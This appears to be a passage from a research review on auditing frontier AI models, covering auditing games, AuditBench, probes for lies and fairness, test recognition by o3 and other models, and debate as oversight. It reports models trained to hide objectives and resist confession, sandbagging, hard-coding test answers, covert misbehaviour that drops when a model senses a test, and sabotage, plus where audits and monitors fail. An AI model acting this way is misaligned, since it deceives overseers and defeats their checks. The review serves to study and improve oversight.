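Outsiders might have found the objective with the right technique. Marks and colleagues started a text about the assistant's strange behaviour and let the model finish it. In 11.4 per cent of samples, the continuation revealed something about reward models. At that rate, an auditor who drew 20 samples would have had a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one such clue. The auditor would not need access to the weights, but would need an interface that accepts text outside the usual chat format and would have to think of trying the technique.

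Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated most of the training on a different base model. After they trained this copy to resist questioning, however, it revealed almost nothing. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into patterns that often correspond to topics or ideas. One pattern appeared whenever the model exploited one of the supposed mistakes, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending films. In the original base model, the same pattern appeared mainly in response to technical and scientific text. An auditor would have had to work out what chemistry terms and film recommendations had in common, and nobody has tested whether a team could.

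The results of grey-box methods also depend on which texts the auditor chooses. *Diff Mining* describes a way to find traces of the 52 mistakes by comparing output probabilities. When the researchers ran it on Spanish texts, it picked out words for colours, because one of the invented mistakes was a preference for colour words in Spanish answers. An auditor who used only English texts could easily have missed that preference.

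Even good access and skill may not be enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of researchers to work out which models were hiding their abilities and which were harmless. The team could examine the models' internals and, later, train the models further, but it still misjudged most of them. According to a post about the project, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, the team was also very confident in several of its wrong verdicts. The organisers had given some harmless models odd habits that made them look as if they were hiding abilities. Marks and colleagues had used only one model, which did have a hidden problem, so their teams could not wrongly accuse a harmless one.

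### AI agents as auditors

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, adds that auditors vary in skill and that it is "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. Anthropic's researchers therefore built AI auditing agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

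The researchers tested three agents. The first played the game that Marks and colleagues had devised, using chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The copies had no deeper access than the single agent, so the gain came from more work and better organisation.

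The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had named. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

These rates may overstate how well the agents perform, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the first agent. The researchers also warn against treating the agents as stand-ins for people. The agents sometimes lost track during a long investigation in a way a human would not, so a tool that helps an agent may help a human auditor less.

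In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human working with an auditing agent identified three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two harmless ones. This was easier than finding the hidden objective, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

### Good evidence that the auditor fails to use

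*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models instead of one. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, one of 14 behaviours. Some copies flattered every user, others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some copies of the model learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as if evaluators had already observed it in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the copies trained on documents initially confessed in about 51 per cent of trials. The researchers then trained all the copies not to confess, again in two ways, which produced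 56 models (14 behaviours × 2 × 2). The stronger method penalised confessions directly and reduced the rate to about 2 per cent.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged at least one correct. The agent could therefore make nine wrong guesses without penalty, which someone hiring a human auditor would be unlikely to accept. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

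| Tool besides ordinary chat | Success rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| One of three simple black-box techniques: writing the first words of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| The same three techniques, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6, 53.2 and 58.0 |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9 |
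| "Honesty steering", a white-box tool that alters activations to make the model more candid | 22.3 |

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but on models given the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. White-box methods did better in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where a tool that answers questions about a model's activations in plain language matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three secret-finding tasks.

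The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a real frontier model with a real flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

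Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by running it on a model and having an AI judge decide whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

- **The agent did not use the tool.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it.
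- **The tool distracted it.** When the agent read Petri's summaries, it put only about a third as many questions to the model itself. In half of those runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.
- **It saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion.** One model grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, and the agent took it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

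Blackwell's guarantee that extra evidence cannot hurt does not apply to this agent, because the agent gave some of the evidence the wrong weight. The agent also had a limited amount of text for each run, so following a false lead left less for better questions. A human team with a week at a company's offices has a similar problem.

The results for plain text continuation come closest to measuring skill. With the simple tool, the agent did no better than with chat alone. When another AI model wrote the prompts, the agent succeeded in 58 per cent of runs, although it had no deeper access to the model being audited. The second model supplied a wide range of good questions, as a skilled auditor would. It also sent many more of them, so part of the gain came from extra effort. Stronger agents may need less of this help, as the researchers expect.

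### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ask how much an auditor loses without deep access, and whether more queries or more computing power can make up for the loss. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained for a single audit task. They vary how much of the target model the probe can see, how many queries it gets and how many parameters (weights) it has, a rough measure of computing power. At the deepest levels of access, the probe can read the activations in the layers that compute the target model's answer, as well as the final output.

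**Fairness gap.** The first task is to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, on artificial data. For each one, the probe had to estimate the fairness gap

Δ = | P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 2) |.

If a classifier gives a positive result for 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers measured the probe's error as the average distance between its estimates and the true gaps. A larger probe cut this error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

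The gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone but needs enough of them. If an auditor simply counted the answers, and each group got a yes about half the time, the standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100. For this task, a company could refuse white-box access and still let an auditor do a good job by allowing plenty of queries.

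**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers. For each query, they looked for a similar input that would get the opposite answer with about the same strength, so the false response would look plausible. The probe had to tell honest responses from false ones. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

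With only the yes or no answer, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, so an auditor in this setting who has only outputs can't expose the fraud by running more queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the raw number behind the answer, and by another 0.06 with the last layer before the output. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe already had access to the model's internals.

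The third task, on lies, used four open language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the transcripts, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt sometimes told the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it answered correctly without that instruction. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt, and the researchers scored it as before.

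Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra transcripts could make up for most of the loss from having no hidden layer. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Mistral was an exception, because more transcripts could fully replace the hidden layers. Using a probe with 25 times as many parameters raised the score by at most 0.035.

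| Task | Queries or transcripts | Parameters in the probe | What helped most | Could something else replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and a larger probe | Deeper access was a poor substitute |
| Manipulated answers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Deeper access | No, if the auditor saw only outputs |
| Lies | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | One hidden layer | Mostly, with many more transcripts |

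The probes' high scores for lie detection held only for the kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer when a user mentioned a harmful purpose. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often lowered the scores on these other kinds of lie, perhaps because the probe had learned to detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. Even with full access, an auditor who reported the 0.99 without checking which kinds of lie it covered would mislead the principal.

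Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should set access, data and computing power together for each purpose, and that auditors and companies could negotiate the mix. This is a sensible lesson from the fairness task, but the exact trade-offs were measured on small classifiers with five input numbers and on one benchmark of lies.

The exchange rates also assume a capable auditor. Goyal and colleagues recommend trying many probe designs for each mix of resources and keeping the best score. For their main charts, they trained a probe 64 times for each mix and kept the run that did best on the test data. For the fairness task, each run included a search over a dozen training settings. They describe the result as a lower bound on what is possible, because somebody might invent a better probe. But a given auditor could do worse, because they would have to think of good designs and recognise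 the best one without the answer key that the researchers had.

In an invented example, five probe designs score 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.92 with white-box access, and all five score 0.80 with black-box access. A study that keeps only the best score will favor white-box access, 0.92 to 0.80. But an auditor who cannot tell the designs apart and picks one at random will average 0.72 with white-box access, less than the 0.80 from black-box access. Goyal and colleagues kept skill high throughout their study, so it cannot show whether anything like this happens. A larger probe does not replace skill, because extra parameters do not help an auditor choose the right design.

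### When the model recognises the test

All of these designs assume that the model behaves the same way during the audit as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that auditors can no longer count on this. Several recent models have written in their chain of thought that they seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a black-box audit will make it look safer than it is. Apollo Research tests models for deception and wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits, so both have an interest in wider access.

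Its best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 while the model worked. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An auditor who could read only o3's answers would have underestimated how often the model misbehaved covertly.

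Models may also recognise a test without writing that they do. Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model mentioned being tested at a rate of 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research asks for access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with weaker safety training. If a company can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested in its own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that the evaluators do not need it.

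The o3 result is a good reason to give auditors more than ordinary API access, but it does not show that they need activations, because the researchers only had to edit text. The case for activations depends more on the Mythos Preview figures. These are harder to interpret because there is no independent record of when a model recognised a test, so nobody can say how many of the internal signs were false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that harmless quirks could set off probes for deception, and Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors worked poorly outside their training data. Auditors who get access to activations will need to know how such tools fail.

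### The comparison nobody has run

None of these experiments gave the same access to skilled and unskilled auditors. Marks and colleagues used teams of researchers, Sheshadri and colleagues used the same AI agent throughout, and Goyal and colleagues kept the best probes. *AuditBench* and the pooled agents suggest that how an auditor uses access can matter as much as the access itself, but neither shows how a lawyer or an accountant would have done. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) comes a little closer to testing ordinary auditors. It reports that AI help raised the average success rate of 71 people at provoking failures from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, but it compares the same people with and without help rather than skilled people with unskilled ones.

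In a direct test, researchers would give skilled and unskilled teams the same flawed model, some with black-box access and some with white-box access, and include harmless models to catch false alarms. They would need many more teams than the four that Marks and colleagues had. If skill raised the success rate from 25 to 75 per cent, a very large effect, they would need about 15 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Measuring the effect separately for each kind of access would take about 60 teams in all.

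## Experiments with non-experts who judge technical evidence

A limited search of research preprints in autumn 2026 found no experiment that compared how many errors lay people and experts caught when examining the same evidence about a frontier model. The closest studies differ from an audit in important ways, but they show where people without the relevant expertise go wrong and what helps them.

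### The nearest matches

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety to audit research projects. One researcher had carried out ten projects honestly, then repeated nine of them, some twice, and deliberately distorted the work so that the report reached a wrong conclusion. For each project, auditors got the report, the code, the results and a log of the researcher's commands. They had 90 minutes to estimate how likely it was that the researcher had distorted the project, and to guess how. They could also run experiments and use AI assistants.

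The auditors did little better than chance at telling distorted projects from honest ones. The median auditor put the probability of distortion at 54 per cent for distorted projects and 40 per cent for honest ones. A randomly chosen distorted project had a 59 per cent chance of drawing more suspicion than a randomly chosen honest one. The range of uncertainty, 37 to 77 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The distorted projects contained 33 planted flaws, and the auditors fully identified the flaw in 27 of their 155 chances to do so, or 17 per cent.

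Fifteen of the auditors described their experience in a questionnaire, and it had no clear relationship with their scores. This is weak evidence that skill does not matter, because some levels of experience had only one or two people and each person's score depended on which projects they happened to get. Shenoy and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a test of expertise, and they think experienced safety researchers might do much better. All the auditors also had AI help, which may have narrowed the gap between novices and specialists.

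The work resembles two of the five audit tasks, judging whether a test measures what it claims to and finding what is missing. In some respects it was easier than auditing a company, because the auditors had a nearly complete log and knew that about half of the projects were distorted. Deliberate distortion may be much rarer in practice. Auditors put the probability of distortion at 50 per cent or more in 30 of 55 audits of distorted projects and in 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If only one project in 100 were distorted, auditors with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 63 honest projects for every distorted one they caught.

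Using several auditors helped more than giving one auditor extra time. With half credit for a partial diagnosis, one auditor found 18.4 per cent of the major flaws in 60 minutes, while two auditors working 30 minutes each found 31.6 per cent between them. But the figure for two auditors counts the better diagnosis of each flaw, and a principal with two conflicting reports would have to work out which one was right.

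*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 software developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant read about two invented supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They got a full impact report for one system and a short card that covered the same topics for the other. They then wrote an email for or against each system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5, giving high marks for a clear recommendation backed by varied arguments specific to the system.

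| Group | Average score with the report | Average score with the card |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers who had the report. Whether people had the card or the report made a bigger difference than which group they were in, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did no better than the rest. But the comparison between groups is rough, because the scorers knew which group had written each email and the tasks differed a little. Developers had to give an ethics committee technical reasons, while members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system.

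A more serious problem for auditing is that the documents contained no planted errors. Participants could get full marks by using the information on the card, whether or not it was true. The study therefore resembles a first reading of a company's risk report, before any of the five audit tasks begins. If a card left out a serious risk, readers might write equally good emails without noticing. One developer thought the card was so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

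*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies a similar idea to the test scores of AI models and includes a version for regulators and other non-technical readers. The cards warn readers when two scores come from tests with different settings. If the company had disclosed its settings, such a warning could have given the lay reader in the bank example part of what they lacked. People who tried the cards in interviews were mostly positive, but the designers have not yet run systematic usability tests.

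### Seeing inside a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with lay people that tested the common hope that anyone who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. The model was simple enough for anyone to read. It estimated the price of a New York flat by multiplying each feature by a fixed amount and adding up the results.

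In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online guessed the prices of 12 flats. Some saw the model's estimate and formula, which had either two features or eight. Others saw only the estimate, and a comparison group had no model. The people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting what the model would estimate, so they had understood it.

The last flat had an unusual layout, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

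Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much information that they did not notice how unusual the flat was. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, the formula made little difference to the people who saw a note pointing out the unusual flats.

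An auditor who has to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is in a similar position, since the method may be fully visible and still not fit the case. The two remedies are also easy to copy. Auditors could write down what they expect from a test before they read the company's result, and someone could mark the most unusual transcripts for them.

But the experiment was much easier than an audit in two ways. Any adult knows that a one-bedroom flat rarely has three bathrooms, whereas a lay auditor has no such common sense about activations. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to hide the unusual flat either. In an audit, a company that chose which transcripts to mark could leave out the worst ones, so the auditor would need somebody independent to choose them.

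Technical training does not remove the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a dataset on people's incomes, a model trained on it, and one of two popular tools that chart how each feature affects the model's predictions. The researchers had built in six kinds of problem from data scientists' work. For instance, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

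| Problem | Data scientists who identified it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not fit the present | 10 |
| Ways to improve the model had to come from only 20 errors | 8 |
| The average age stood in for missing ages | 4 |
| Two features recorded the same thing, education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| The same kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

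Nearly everyone identified one problem, which a lay auditor could have raised by asking how old the data were. Finding the problems that most of the data scientists missed required a close look at the charts and the data behind them.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and found that many trusted the tools too much and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even after a standard tutorial. Some leaned towards deploying a model despite noticing suspicious things about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated charts that made no sense. The more experienced data scientists did this less, which is some evidence that experience protects people from misreading such tools, but the study included no lay people.

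The participants' task in this design also comes closest to judging whether a test or model does what it should. But the planted problems were ordinary, undisguised mistakes, and the researchers asked questions that pointed participants to the relevant features, whereas an auditor would have to think of those questions first.

### One adviser or two

A principal without technical expertise usually depends on someone else to explain logs and charts. AI safety researchers have studied this situation because people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

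Their experiments compare two methods. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer to a question, and the judge can ask the adviser questions before deciding. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. A principal who hears only the company's account of its tests is in a position similar to the judge's in consultancy. Adding an independent auditor who may disagree with the company makes the situation more like a debate, which Goldman thought could help a novice choose between experts.

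Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in 2018, and early results depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. In 2022, short debates did not improve the accuracy of judges who had little access to the underlying information. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges then did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters no such advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own.

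These experiments also showed how a lone adviser can mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors under consultancy in the study by Michael and colleagues arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges in the 2024 experiments agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. A company that sends its most persuasive engineer to explain a test may therefore leave a lay principal worse informed.

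Two recent studies measured what human judges believed before and after they heard the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Non-experts recruited online made 507 judgments across all the study's set-ups. Each judge had to pick the true statement out of two. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and in the debates each had three turns of at most 100 words.

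| Subject and method | Correct before, per cent | Correct after, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Little-known science, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Little-known science, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Little-known science, debate and a majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Little-known science, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

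In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after a consultancy. For the COVID-19 claims, the final gap in accuracy between the two methods was ten points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The 16-point gain in the science experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the judges in the debate group started ten points below those in the consultancy group and had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups of this size, the final nine-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the debate judges' final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The debate corrected some false beliefs, but a principal who relied on one such judge would still be wrong about two times in five.

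Votes did better, though the researchers calculated them afterwards from the same judgments. Discussing the question after the debate did not help. In the groups that did so, 63.0 per cent of judges were right before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0 per cent of those in which the judge reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A lay panel could therefore record each member's verdict and confidence before the members discuss the question, and ask for more evidence when confidence is low.

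Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they had AI models judge the debates on the principal's behalf. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. Before the debates, both models were already far more accurate than the human judges, so most of their accuracy came from what they already knew. They would not have such prior knowledge of a company's unpublished test results.

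Debate does not remove the need for a skilled judge, either. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) found that a debater gains more from telling the truth as the judge becomes more capable, but a consultant does not. A second adviser may therefore be more useful to a principal with some technical knowledge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an experiment with four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four methods did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

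In an audit, a debate would be most useful for judging whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, with the auditor and the company's engineer on opposite sides. This would be harder than in the experiments, where each question had a known answer and someone in each debate argued for it. In an audit, both sides may be wrong, or nobody may think of the objection that matters.

The two debaters also had equal access to the facts, whereas an auditor who has not seen the logs cannot tell the principal what the engineer is leaving out. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which debate helped only if the debaters could classify answers better than the judge. An auditor with a few days of black-box access might not meet that condition.

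Consultancy also differs from a company's briefing in that the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half of the time, whereas a company chooses what to argue. Kenton and colleagues tried a version called open consultancy, in which the adviser picks a side. Even that adviser has no product to release, so the accuracy of its judges is weak evidence of how far a principal can trust a company.

### Judges in court

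American courts depend heavily on people who must assess experts without sharing their training. In its 1993 Daubert ruling, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether expert evidence is scientifically sound before a jury hears it. Judges may ask whether a test could show the theory to be false, what the method's error rate is, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Many state courts have adopted similar rules.

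An auditor could likewise ask an AI company what result would have led the testers to conclude that the model was dangerous, and how often the test misses a capability that a model has. Anyone can ask these questions, but an auditor needs technical skill to judge the answers. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of a representative sample of 400 state judges, which asked how useful the Daubert criteria were and also examined how well the judges understood what the criteria mean scientifically and how they might apply them. A principal could examine a prospective auditor in the same way, by asking for an explanation of elicitation and then for an example of a test that lacked it.

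Studies of published rulings from those years suggest that judges examined expert evidence more actively after Daubert, but still tended to rely more on general acceptance than on the newer criteria when deciding what to admit. General acceptance is the easiest criterion for lay people to use because they only need to find out what the experts think. It is also the least useful for frontier AI, where a test may be only a few months old.

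A later national survey, *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), asked judges about forensic methods such as DNA analysis and bite mark comparison. On average, they seemed to underestimate the error rates of most methods, but much less than lay people and lawyers do, and less than some forensic practitioners. Repeated contact with technical evidence may therefore help people judge it, even if they never practise the science. Practising the science doesn't guarantee realistic estimates of error rates, perhaps because people tend to believe in their own methods.

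In a survey, judges with more training said they excluded a larger share of the forensic evidence put before them. This does not prove that training improved their decisions, because sceptical judges may seek out more training and the survey did not establish whether the judges excluded the right evidence.

A judge deciding whether to admit a forensic method faces much the same question as an auditor deciding whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. But the judge usually has lawyers on both sides looking for weaknesses, and researchers may have studied the method's errors for many years. A new test of a frontier model may have no known error rate. The auditor would then need engineering skills to estimate it, for example by running the test on models known to have the capability.

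### Help from AI assistants

An auditor who cannot interpret a log can now ask an AI model to explain it. The evidence on whether this improves their judgments is mixed, and the most relevant studies used experts or groups with varying levels of experience.

In *DeepFact* (2026), experts checked factual claims in long research reports. When they worked alone, they judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. They became much more accurate when they reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and stronger agents improved their accuracy more. The experts often accepted the agent's correct suggestions and rejected its wrong ones.

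Checking a claim against several sources resembles the audit task of confirming that a document exists, except that the checker must also judge whether the document supports what the company says. The experts could look up the sources themselves, but an auditor can do this only if the company hands over the documents behind its claims. A lay auditor may also find it harder to tell when the AI agent is wrong.

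The audits of distorted research projects were less encouraging. Shenoy and colleagues gave most of their auditors two reports on each project written by Claude Opus 4.8. With half credit for partial diagnoses, a single AI report covered an average of 27.9 per cent of the major flaws. The auditors, who could read the AI reports, run experiments and consult other assistants, averaged 25.2 per cent. If they had kept the better of the two AI diagnoses for each flaw, they would have reached 38.2 per cent.

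The auditors therefore did not pass on much of what the AI model had found, somewhat like the agent in *AuditBench* that had good evidence and did not use it. When describing which tools had been useful, auditors mentioned the supplied AI reports in only 21 of 93 audits. They may have had good reason to be wary, because the reports also contained wrong suggestions, and picking out the right ones takes some of the same skill as finding the flaws. The experts in *DeepFact* had an easier choice because they dealt with one claim and one verdict at a time.

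The auditors' own probabilities were not much use to a principal either. Shenoy and colleagues measured their average squared error, for which lower is better. The auditors scored 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 that somebody would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. The judges' confidence after the debates had been a better guide, perhaps because they had only two statements to choose between.

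Newer AI models working alone did better than the human auditors did with older ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8 per cent of the flaws, compared with 17.4 per cent for the auditors, even though it could not run experiments. This difference may be due to chance. The auditors could not use Claude Fable 5.1 because it came out after the study's cut-off date, so a lay auditor with a current assistant might do better than they did.

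However, the companies that make the strongest assistants are also the ones under audit. An auditor who used a company's own model to examine that company would need another way to check the model's conclusions, such as a rival's model or a human specialist. Different reviewers notice different flaws, and the human auditors fully identified one that none of the nine AI models found even in part. But when Shenoy and colleagues combined every human and AI report, 13 of the 33 flaws had still not been fully diagnosed.

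## Case reports from expert reviewers inside AI companies

In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors had 90 minutes for each project, and the researchers knew which flaws they had planted. Reviewers who work inside AI companies get days or weeks, but nobody has a list of flaws to check their findings against. METR has published accounts of three kinds of this work: reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, an assessment of four companies' internal models, and an investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI.

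METR wrote these accounts about its own work, and the companies could remove confidential details. Neither a lay team nor a second expert team examined the same material, so the accounts cannot show how much expertise added. They are detailed enough, though, for readers to consider whether someone without technical training could have reached each finding.

### Taking a safety argument apart

The reviewer of a risk report has to work out which of its claims support which others. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists eight main claims in the section on misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The third claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that Anthropic has not noticed.

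Four smaller claims support it. Experience with earlier models suggests such a flaw is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to go wrong and a review of these models' own training each suggest it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour suggest it is "unlikely". None of the four reaches "very unlikely" alone, so the argument depends on combining them.

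As with Goldman's agreeing experts, four reassuring signs are stronger evidence than one only if they would not all mislead at once. For example, if models behave well because they recognise tests, the latest test results and the experience with earlier models could both be falsely reassuring. Anthropic lists undetected test recognition among the limitations of its case. A careful lay reader could see that the argument relies on the four claims being somewhat independent, but only someone who knows the tests and the training can judge how far they depend on one another.

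METR picks out the main claims in a company's report and rates each on whether the company has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR itself agrees with the claim on all the evidence it has. It calls a problem "critical" only if it is bad enough to make METR reject the report's key conclusion. Separate ratings are useful because a company can reach a true conclusion by a poor argument.

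The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). That report had concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

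### A survey of 16 employees

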